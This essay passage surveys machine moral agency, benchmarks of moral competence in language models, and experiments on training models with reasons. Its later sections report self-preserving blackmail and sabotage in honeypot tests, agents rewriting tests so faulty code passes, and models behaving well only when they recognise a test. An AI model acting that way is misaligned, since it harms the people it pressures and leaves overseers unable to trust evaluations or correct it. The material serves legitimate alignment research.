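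Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, is closer to Véliz. Rousse thinks people hold one another accountable because they can make up their own minds, stand by their conclusions and revise them for good reasons. A cat may expect food when it hears a tin opener, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence. Rousse calls this ability "reflective self-consciousness" and describes it as an experiential capacity. But the abilities Rousse lists include keeping a commitment over time, noticing conflicts with other commitments, correcting mistakes and explaining oneself to others. Semler could reply that the robot might do all of this without feeling anything, so Rousse needs a further argument that these abilities involve experience. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explicitly leaves open whether full moral agency and responsibility require consciousness.

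### Duties without claims

If Semler is right, a machine could have duties even though nobody could wrong it. Semler thinks that moral patients must be conscious, so this machine would be an agent but not a patient. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, explore the same possibility without committing themselves to it. They suggest that a patient must be able to register consciously that something has helped or frustrated its interests, which a non-conscious machine couldn't do. This needn't involve pleasure or pain. A "Vulcan", an imaginary being that is conscious but never feels good or bad, could still register that its plans had failed.

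Floridi and Sanders called a moral agent that isn't a moral patient "utterly unrealistic", on the grounds that nothing could affect it. But people can affect a machine by breaking it without necessarily wronging it.

Such a machine's moral relationships would be very one-sided. It might have a duty to keep a promise to a patient, but nobody would wrong the machine by breaking a promise to it. Its duties might also be more demanding than a human's. People can justifiably refuse to run into a burning building because their own lives count too, but the machine couldn't refuse for that reason.

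Semler's view faces a problem because the robot needs real desires in order to act. If it really wants something, it isn't obvious why frustrating that desire wouldn't matter morally. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes several theories on which desires or agency could make a machine a moral patient even if it had no experiences. Veit defends the opposite view in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, holding that nothing can go well or badly for a being that isn't conscious. Semler acknowledges that the robot would have some moral status if one of the theories based on desires or agency were true.

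Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a machine with both moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of its own good, would be a person with claims of its own. They reason that people owe justification to anyone whose ends others can help or hinder. But a machine with only a sense of justice would have no such ends, so even their view seems to leave room for an agent to whom nobody owes justification.

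### Blaming something that feels nothing

Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", since being locked in a cell is a punishment only for those who value freedom. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, had already argued that a machine could be responsible for its actions even if no one could punish it. Semler agrees at least about praise, arguing that a robot could deserve it even though there would be no point in praising the robot to make it happy.

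Whether a machine that feels nothing can be punished depends on what punishment is for. If punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, such a machine can't be punished. If the aim is to prevent further harm, the threat of a shutdown might work on a machine that wanted to keep running, whether or not it felt afraid. Blame often has a different aim, which is to get the wrongdoer to admit the wrong and try to put it right. In one of Semler's examples, a zombie that has hurt someone explains why that was wrong and offers compensation. Many victims would accept the compensation, but some would also want the zombie to feel sorry, which it can't do because it has no feelings.

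Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, accepts that even if a non-conscious machine were a genuine moral agent and reasoned as well as a human, people might sometimes have good reason to prefer the human, because some relationships and some forms of responsibility require feelings or moral status. In the podcast, Semler gives the example of a bail hearing, where the defendant may need whoever makes the decision to recognize them as a person, as well as to estimate the risk of reoffending accurately.

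Courts try hard not to punish the innocent, mainly because doing so wrongs them. If nobody can wrong a machine, there is less reason not to blame it for something it didn't do, which makes it an ideal scapegoat. So designers could still escape blame, as Véliz worries, even if Semler is right that machines could be moral agents.

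## What do tests show about moral competence in language models?

A language model can explain why it is wrong to stamp on somebody's toe. This is unsurprising, because its training data contains so many similar explanations. To find out whether such answers reflect more than imitation, researchers need tests that a good imitator would fail.

In the *Nature* paper *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, describe what tests of moral competence might look like. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they distinguish *moral performance*, giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A pupil who copies the answers to a maths test can perform well without being competent. *Anthropomorphism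 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. In people, competence often explains performance, but a language model's good performance might have another explanation.

Moral competence in this sense requires less than moral agency. A competent machine must detect a consideration and treat it as a reason, but it doesn't have to be something people could fairly blame.

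Haas and colleagues describe three problems in testing for moral competence. The *facsimile problem* is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. *Moral multidimensionality* means that a verdict depends on weighing many considerations at once and ignoring irrelevant ones. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The third problem, *pluralism*, is that norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so there is often no single answer key. Better test design cannot remove this problem, and the paper suggests that writing evaluations for particular cultures may take a global effort.

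Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests to distinguish moral competence from imitation. These tests use cases that are unlikely to be familiar to a model and that invite a wrong answer. One case involves artificial insemination that makes a man the biological half-brother of the child he raises as a father, as would happen if his own father donated the sperm. If a model relies on resemblance to familiar cases, its answer might object that this is incest. If it responds to reasons, its answer would consider what is wrong with incest, point out that the donor and the mother needn't be related, and perhaps focus instead on what to tell the child.

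In other tests, researchers look for positive evidence of competence by varying the details of one scenario, some of which matter morally and some of which don't. For example, a model's verdict on a lie should change if the lie is told to keep a surprise party secret, but not if it is told on Tuesday instead of Monday. This is close to a test of what Semler calls regulative control, the ability to choose differently when the reasons differ.

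Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The paper's argument supports the weaker conclusion that existing tests can't show whether current systems have it.

### Finding what matters

Most tests of moral competence skip its first step, which is finding the morally relevant features of a case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the views of experts or crowdworkers. Only 3 tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. About a third tested in some way whether models could weigh the morally relevant features, but by the survey's count only one paper gave models a raw stream of information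 and left them to find those features themselves.

The other papers used cases that somebody had already simplified. The writer of a typical test case leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses morally loaded words such as "steal" and "save", and ends by asking what the person should do. The writer has therefore already picked out what matters, the task that was so hard for Graff's healthcare robot.

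Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared models with people on both kinds of case. This is the closest existing test of ethical sensitivity. They asked for the morally relevant features of a case, how important each one is, why it matters, an overall judgment, and any further information that would help.

Their first experiment used 12 published cases. In one of them, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine to save either a child or an elderly patient. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and 22 members of the public gave answers. Another 590 people then read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

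The second experiment used 12 new cases, which the models could not have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant detail. They also included answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the answers.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests:

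probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

The table gives the scores for identifying morally relevant features, with the public's answers set at 0. The chance of beating the public's answer is in brackets.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
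| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse at finding what mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing it. But no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. So these models seem to have had more trouble detecting moral considerations than explaining them. Julie has roughly the opposite problem, because she notices every consideration but can't explain any of them.

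The gaps are modest, and the comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. "Worse than humans" therefore means worse than a fairly good human answer. The humans' advantage can't easily explain why the models did worse in the second experiment, since the humans had it in both. The philosophers did no better than the public, either because their training doesn't help with this task or because the judges didn't recognize when it did. The new cases differed from the old ones in several ways at once, so it isn't clear whether the irrelevant detail caused the models' decline.

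All six models are now old. Some of the same researchers tested eight newer ones in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026): GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4. They gave each model 1,000 short cases, first without added noise and then with it. The noise was an emotional or neutral story placed before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat beforehand. A model that can identify the morally relevant features should list much the same ones every time.

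Software, rather than human judges, compared the answers. It converted each listed feature into a vector and measured how closely the features from the clean and noisy versions matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers to unrelated cases scored 0.61 on average. The models' answers to clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86, while a tiny older model often scored about as low as answers to unrelated cases. Noise often changed how many features a model listed but apparently not what they were about.

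This is good evidence that newer models are hard to distract, but weaker evidence that they would pass the harder 2025 test, because the new cases are full of moral vocabulary. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and the researchers kept those that scored highest on a dictionary of moral words. A model could pick out words for betrayal and cruelty from a page of irrelevant text but fail to recognize a betrayal that isn't named. The researchers also point out that a model would score perfectly if it gave the same bland list for every version of a case.

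### When the wording changes the verdict

A person can notice a consideration without giving it any weight. Researchers can test whether a model treats something as a reason by changing details that are not reasons and seeing whether its verdict changes.

Language models' moral judgments often change with the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models were untenable. UAB Reporter quotes a similar finding from the *Nature* paper, in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick from multiple choices or write a brief open reply.

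In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings matched human ratings significantly less well on the reworded scenarios, though the size of the drop varied between models. We would expect this if the models did well on the originals partly because their training data included those scenarios or very similar ones.

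A stricter test is whether moral judgments are transitive. Anyone who thinks that cruelty is worse than cheating, and that cheating is worse than disloyalty, should also think that cruelty is worse than disloyalty. If they say that disloyalty is worse than cruelty, no ranking of the three wrongs can fit their judgments, so those judgments didn't come from a stable view about which wrong is worse.

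In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two briefly described wrongs was worse. The wrongs fell under seven principles, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model saw six sets of these pairs, at different levels of severity. It saw each set twice, with the order of the two options reversed the second time, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

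The researchers took the probability of each answer directly from the model. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the choices weakly, meaning that the model was more likely to choose the higher-ranked option in every pair. That probability was at least 90% for every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets passed a more lenient test that allowed a model to switch between several consistent rankings.

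Changing only which option came first altered the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad. That shift is too large to be a harmless swap between wrongs that are about equally bad.

Averages alone would have hidden most of this. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models produced neat, very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study put the same two wrongs first and last. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. Studies that report human-like values in language models commonly average in this way.

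There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The models had to answer at once, without the step-by-step reasoning that current models can do before they reply, and models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions. People's moral choices are also sensitive to the order of the options. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets, and newer models that have time to reason may well be more consistent. But a model that answers thousands of users a day without reasoning first will give many of them answers that depend on the order of the options.

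Tests with distracting passages suggest a further gap between noticing moral considerations and weighing them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Shaw and colleagues found an irrelevant emotional passage could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. When Kilov and colleagues (2026) inserted passages from the same collection, the features their models listed stayed much the same. The studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model could perhaps keep listing the right considerations while an irrelevant passage changed its verdict.

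### Scoring the reasoning

In Hills's account, understanding why an action is wrong includes being able to explain it, and language models are better at explaining than at any of the other abilities she lists. But it is hard to tell whether a fluent explanation is also a good one. In about half the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts. *Position* (2026), a later paper on the same evaluations, adds that researchers typically check a justification for consistency or ask people to rate it, without testing whether it supports the decision.

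*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to score the reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some from people seeking advice and some in which an AI must act for itself. A group of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, such as naming a particular person whom the decision would affect. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things that good reasoning should avoid. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. Most of the dilemmas have two defensible answers, so the benchmark doesn't reward either choice.

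The researchers applied this to the "thinking traces" of 14 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. A thinking trace is the working that a model produces before its answer. For some commercial models, only a summary was available.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
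| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

The models were best at avoiding harm and worst at weighing considerations against each other, which is the skill closest to treating them as reasons. In one case about AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini's answer noted that pupils who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer did not. Scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict scores on MoReBench. The largest model in a family was usually not the best, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their working and so meet more criteria.

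Experts also score about 50%. When the researchers asked experts to write high-quality reasoning for 30 of the cases, two groups arguing for opposite conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, since nobody covers every point that another philosopher would raise.

Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underrates the models for a related reason. The philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write the analysis. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for 100 of the cases, the criteria from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

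That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the models reason well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote criteria that covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Either listing moral considerations is easy for any language model, or a general item such as "considers everyone affected" earns credit for many specific points. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4. A test on which small models do as well as much stronger ones probably isn't measuring the difficult part of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

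MoReBench contains some evidence on whether a model's reasoning produces its answer. Across the 14 models, the scores for thinking traces and final answers were only loosely related, whereas one might expect models that reason well to answer well too if their reasoning produced their answers. The correlation was 0.47 after a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and with so few models neither figure was statistically significant. Final answers are also much longer than the traces, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers can't judge the quality of a model's answers from the quality of its reasoning, or the reverse.

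*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a more demanding test, which challenges each step of a model's argument with a critical question designed for that type of argument. A model that only imitates reasoning should struggle to defend particular steps, so the test should detect one that has only memorized conclusions. But human writing also contains many replies to objections, and a model that had learned to imitate those would be harder to detect.

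MoReBench also touches on pluralism with a separate set of 150 cases, in which models had to reason within a given moral theory. They averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. The lower score for virtue ethics, the theory with the fewest rules, is consistent with McDowell's view that virtue can't be reduced to rules.

### An agent that copies a cheat

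In the tests so far, models have only written about moral problems. Snoswell and colleagues say that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them, and Kilov and colleagues say that their results from written cases don't carry over to conduct. In Semler's terms, a model might detect a moral consideration and explain it perfectly but still lack regulative control when carrying out a task.

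Suppose, for example, that an agent writes software honestly when it works alone. Then it joins a team and sees a teammate rewrite a test so that faulty code passes. The supervisor accepts the teammate's work, and the agent starts rewriting tests this way too.

On a charitable reading, an agent that copies a teammate's cheat after a supervisor accepts it has learned something about the rules. The shortcut may be allowed, so taking it is a sensible response to new information. Researchers could test this reading by having the supervisor reject the cheat, which would give the agent fairly clear evidence that cheating isn't allowed. If the agent copied the cheat anyway, this reading would not explain its behavior.

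People also cheat more when they see colleagues cheating, and we don't conclude from this that they aren't moral agents. But if an agent copied even a cheat that had been rejected, its good behaviour when alone could hardly have come from a firm objection to cheating. Arpaly's Deirdre still refuses to do wrong after a clever teacher has convinced her that morality requires the wrong act, whereas this agent would need much less persuading.

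### When the model knows it is a test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The results were accurate, but they didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road. The cars didn't understand what they were doing, so a system can behave differently when tested without being cunning or even having goals.

Language models have plenty of clues that they are being tested. One of the published cases in the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues is about Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Psychologists have used this case to study moral reasoning for decades, and a model trained on their work is likely to recognize it. Even new cases look like tests when they are tidy and end with "What should she do?"

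Recognition matters because of how evidence works. Suppose a model passes a test of honesty. How much this should raise anyone's confidence depends on how likely a dishonest model would have been to pass:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds before × P(pass if honest) / P(pass if dishonest)

If an honest model passes a test 95% of the time and a dishonest one 50%, a pass nearly doubles the odds that the model is honest. But if the dishonest model recognizes the test and behaves well, it also passes 95% of the time, and a pass provides no evidence. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the dishonest model would do just as well each time. This problem is serious for the simulated votes that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar propose as a test of whether a machine acts from principles of justice, because the test depends on the machine treating every simulated vote as real.

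Failures are more informative than successes. A model has little reason to make itself look worse than it is, so the rankings that flipped with the order of the options are evidence against its moral competence whether or not it recognized the test. Cheating would be weaker evidence, because an agent that thought its task was an exercise might treat cheating as harmless, just as people do things in video games that they would never do in real life.

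Researchers can make tests harder for models to recognize by hiding the moral question in ordinary work. For example, they could ask an agent to tidy a supplier's spreadsheet in which one column shows that the brakes on a children's bicycle keep failing. The agent would have to notice the failures without any moral language to prompt it, treat them as a reason to interrupt the job, and tell somebody why. The task would therefore test detection, weighing and explanation together.

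## Does training on reasons work better than training on right answers?

Besides testing finished models, researchers can train two models on the same right answers and show only one of them the reasons. If understanding contributes to correct behaviour, the model that saw the reasons should behave better in new situations, especially those unlike its training. Otherwise, the two should behave alike.

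A difference between the models wouldn't prove that either understands anything, because training on reasons might help in some way that doesn't involve understanding. But it would be some evidence against the view that a machine's moral explanations have no more effect on what it does than the comments on LADYBIRD's decision tree.

### Blackmail by email

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe experiments of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. They tested models with "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, the model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account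 of the same work, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, which had only been trained to predict text. Both models finished that training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the training text couldn't have described them.

The researchers think the misconduct came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. When given Kyle's emails, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

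They first tried to reduce misconduct by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the tests, keeping only transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. The rate of misconduct, averaged over the three kinds of test, fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. In the new responses, the model resisted temptation as it had in the old ones, but discussed its values and obligations at greater length. After this training, misconduct fell to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got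 similar results.

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. In the published samples, the response written without extra instructions also gives a reason, that sabotage would compromise the model's integrity. In the response written with them, the model also plans to document the unfair situation and raise it through proper channels. So the more effective training set contained more reasoning and probably slightly better conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also report that training works better when an instruction to stop at nothing precedes the well-behaved responses. That instruction gives no reason to behave well, so reasons can't be the only thing that matters.

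### Advice for other people

The more impressive result comes from a training set that hardly resembles the tests. In it, users facing dilemmas ask for advice, and the model only has to reply. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid. Attacks are getting faster, and the user wants to let software take bigger defensive steps without human approval, even though an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a threshold for when the software can act alone and asks what went wrong that time. It suggests that the software could take small, reversible steps by itself and moderate ones while notifying the human analysts, but should wait for a human before doing anything that could seriously disrupt the power supply.

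Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
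| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one step to measure its effect. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a scenario and improved it, then drafted an answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. A fresh copy of Claude then read the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Misconduct was 2% when the scenarios weren't improved, which made little difference. Leaving out the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

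Training on discussions of ethical dilemmas isn't enough, and the quality of the answers matters a great deal. But the rewrite could change the tone, the recommendation and the reasons all at once, and the ablation doesn't separate these effects. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the material that improved it, so it could already produce the better answers when given the constitution. The training may have made the model use an ability it already had, as can happen with people, without giving it any new moral insight.

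Anthropic reports that training on test-like scenarios lowered misconduct on the honeypots but did not improve results on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of that assessment. These results are what one would expect if reasons carried over to new cases and drilled answers did not.

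Two released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, though Haiku 4.5's score is not very impressive because it had trained on honeypots too.

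### Judgment and rules

Anthropic favoured training on reasons before it published these results. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares guiding a model with clear rules and relying on its good judgment. Rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to spot, and they are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But they don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Good judgment can adapt to new situations, but it is less predictable and harder to check.

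The constitution generally favours judgment over rules, and explains most of the rules it does lay down. Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself". To do that, Claude would need something like the ability Hills describes, to draw the right conclusion from the reasons. The tactical approach to cars is nearly the opposite, since experts work out what matters so that the machine doesn't have to.

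Anthropic's argument against unexplained rules is partly about how training works. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this did the person no good, it might also come to see itself as the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. It might then carry that attitude into conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

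An earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. *Claude's new constitution* says Anthropic changed its approach because models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. The new document still gives plenty of specific guidance. Shany points to its definitions, worked examples and ranking of priorities in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

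It also contains a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. These are meant to hold even if someone convinces Claude that ethics requires otherwise, so here Anthropic wants a model like Arpaly's Deirdre, who refuses to do wrong however clever the argument. Claude should also not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning. Askell and colleagues' reason is that imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. So even the company that relies most openly on moral understanding doesn't rely on it alone, which seems wise.

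### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The Anthropic experiments mix reasons with better writing, better conduct and more careful deliberation. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reasons more cleanly in an experiment involving cheese.

The experiment used two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy was first trained on synthetic documents about a different "model spec", a description of how the model should behave. Both specs contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but gave different reasons for them. In one spec, the reason was that the model valued affordable things, and in the other, that it valued things associated with America. Both copies were then trained on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed those preferences.

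The examples are consistent with either value, or with just a preference for cream cheese. Yet the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed their values less consistently. The reasons and the examples therefore worked together, with the reasons determining which value the models learned from the examples.

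This partly answers Graff, whose healthcare robot was meant to protect a patient from gluten but learned from examples to keep him away from anything shaped like bread. Graff was right that any finite set of examples fits many patterns. But designers can tell a language model which pattern they mean before it sees the examples, and the model seems to use what they tell it.

The same training instilled both values equally well, which is less encouraging. Nothing in the experiment suggests that either model considered whether being American is a good reason to like a cheese. Anyone who can edit the driving planner's file can set its weights, and these models adopted the reasons they were given in much the same way.

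Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents that discover they may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it, for instance by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models trained first on documents about this spec, then on simple conversations in which an assistant followed it. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations that included step-by-step reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without the documents. Training on the reasons first may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs, although a test on which both methods score almost perfectly can't show whether one is still better.

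Another experiment compared reasons with rules directly, using three specs that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone, so the benefit was not unique to giving reasons.

Explanations did work better against one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This fits the idea that a rule is easier to twist, even sincerely, for someone who knows only its wording than for someone who knows its purpose. However, the finding concerns what the models wrote as they reasoned, which may not be what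 determined their behavior.

### Gemini's attempt

Li and colleagues worked with Anthropic, and two of their advisers also contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, so their study isn't an independent check. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* comes closest to one. It is an informal report on training Gemini 3 Flash with similar methods.

The researchers trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with good traits, then on chats in which an assistant displayed those traits. They chose four tests unlike the training. In one, the model played a therapist and had to avoid confirming a client's delusions over a long conversation. In another, a second model spent five turns trying different tactics to make it violate a trait. The chats improved behaviour on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most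 of the tests, often adding to the gains from the chats, but the researchers got them to work only after many weeks of failed attempts.

This supports the claim that good conduct can carry over to unfamiliar situations. It doesn't confirm the claim about reasons, because Google DeepMind reports no comparison between training with and without reasons. The trait document that worked best did explain how to trade traits off and when not to follow them, but the researchers didn't test how much those explanations contributed.

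Their attempt to teach the model "appropriate agency" failed. The training examples showed it asking for clarification of vague questions, and it learned to ask for clarification all the time, even of "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask without teaching it the reason for asking. A person who understood the reason would be unlikely to make this mistake.

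*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion for animals. It mentions that such documents might work simply because they are more recent than the rest of the model's basic training. That could explain part of the benefit in other studies, but not the cheese result, because both of those models were trained on their documents at the same stage and still turned out differently.

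### Reasons, character or exam technique

If the models grasp the reasons, training should improve their behavior in all the cases where those reasons apply, and only in those. A model that understood what is wrong with blackmailing Kyle would also avoid subtler kinds of pressure that its training never mentioned, but would still be willing to send a customer a firm reminder about an unpaid bill. The best evidence for this reading is that a model trained on giving advice also acted well under threat. It went through five options in Kyle's case and chose to comply, noting that the company's leaders were entitled to change their priorities. Before training, models that chose blackmail had called it an ethical grey area and gone ahead anyway.

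The training may instead have taught the model a character, which it then keeps in new situations. If so, stories about admirable AIs should help even if they never mention the temptation in the test, and they do. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about fictional AIs that set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories to other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In one experiment, a large collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

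It also predicts that good behaviour should weaken when the model plays a different character. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Being called by a different name wouldn't generally make a person more willing to do this. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

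These two readings overlap, because part of having a good character is treating the right things as reasons. Julie, who can't explain her good deeds, has little besides her character to guide her, and Sliwa credits her with deep understanding. But Lawfare warns that calling Claude a "good person" distorts what the model is and makes it easier to market and to trust. The effect of the name suggests that this warning is fair, since a virtue that depends on the role one is playing is shallow at best.

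The least flattering explanation is that the models have learned to recognize tests. Training might have taught them to treat a contrived scenario as a test, where before they treated it as fiction. If so, they would score very well on honeypots but behave no better in ordinary work. This explanation fits the models trained on test-like scenarios rather well, but it fits the advice result less well, since those conversations look nothing like the tests and training on them also improved results on the wider assessment. But that assessment is a test too, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that their evaluations can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

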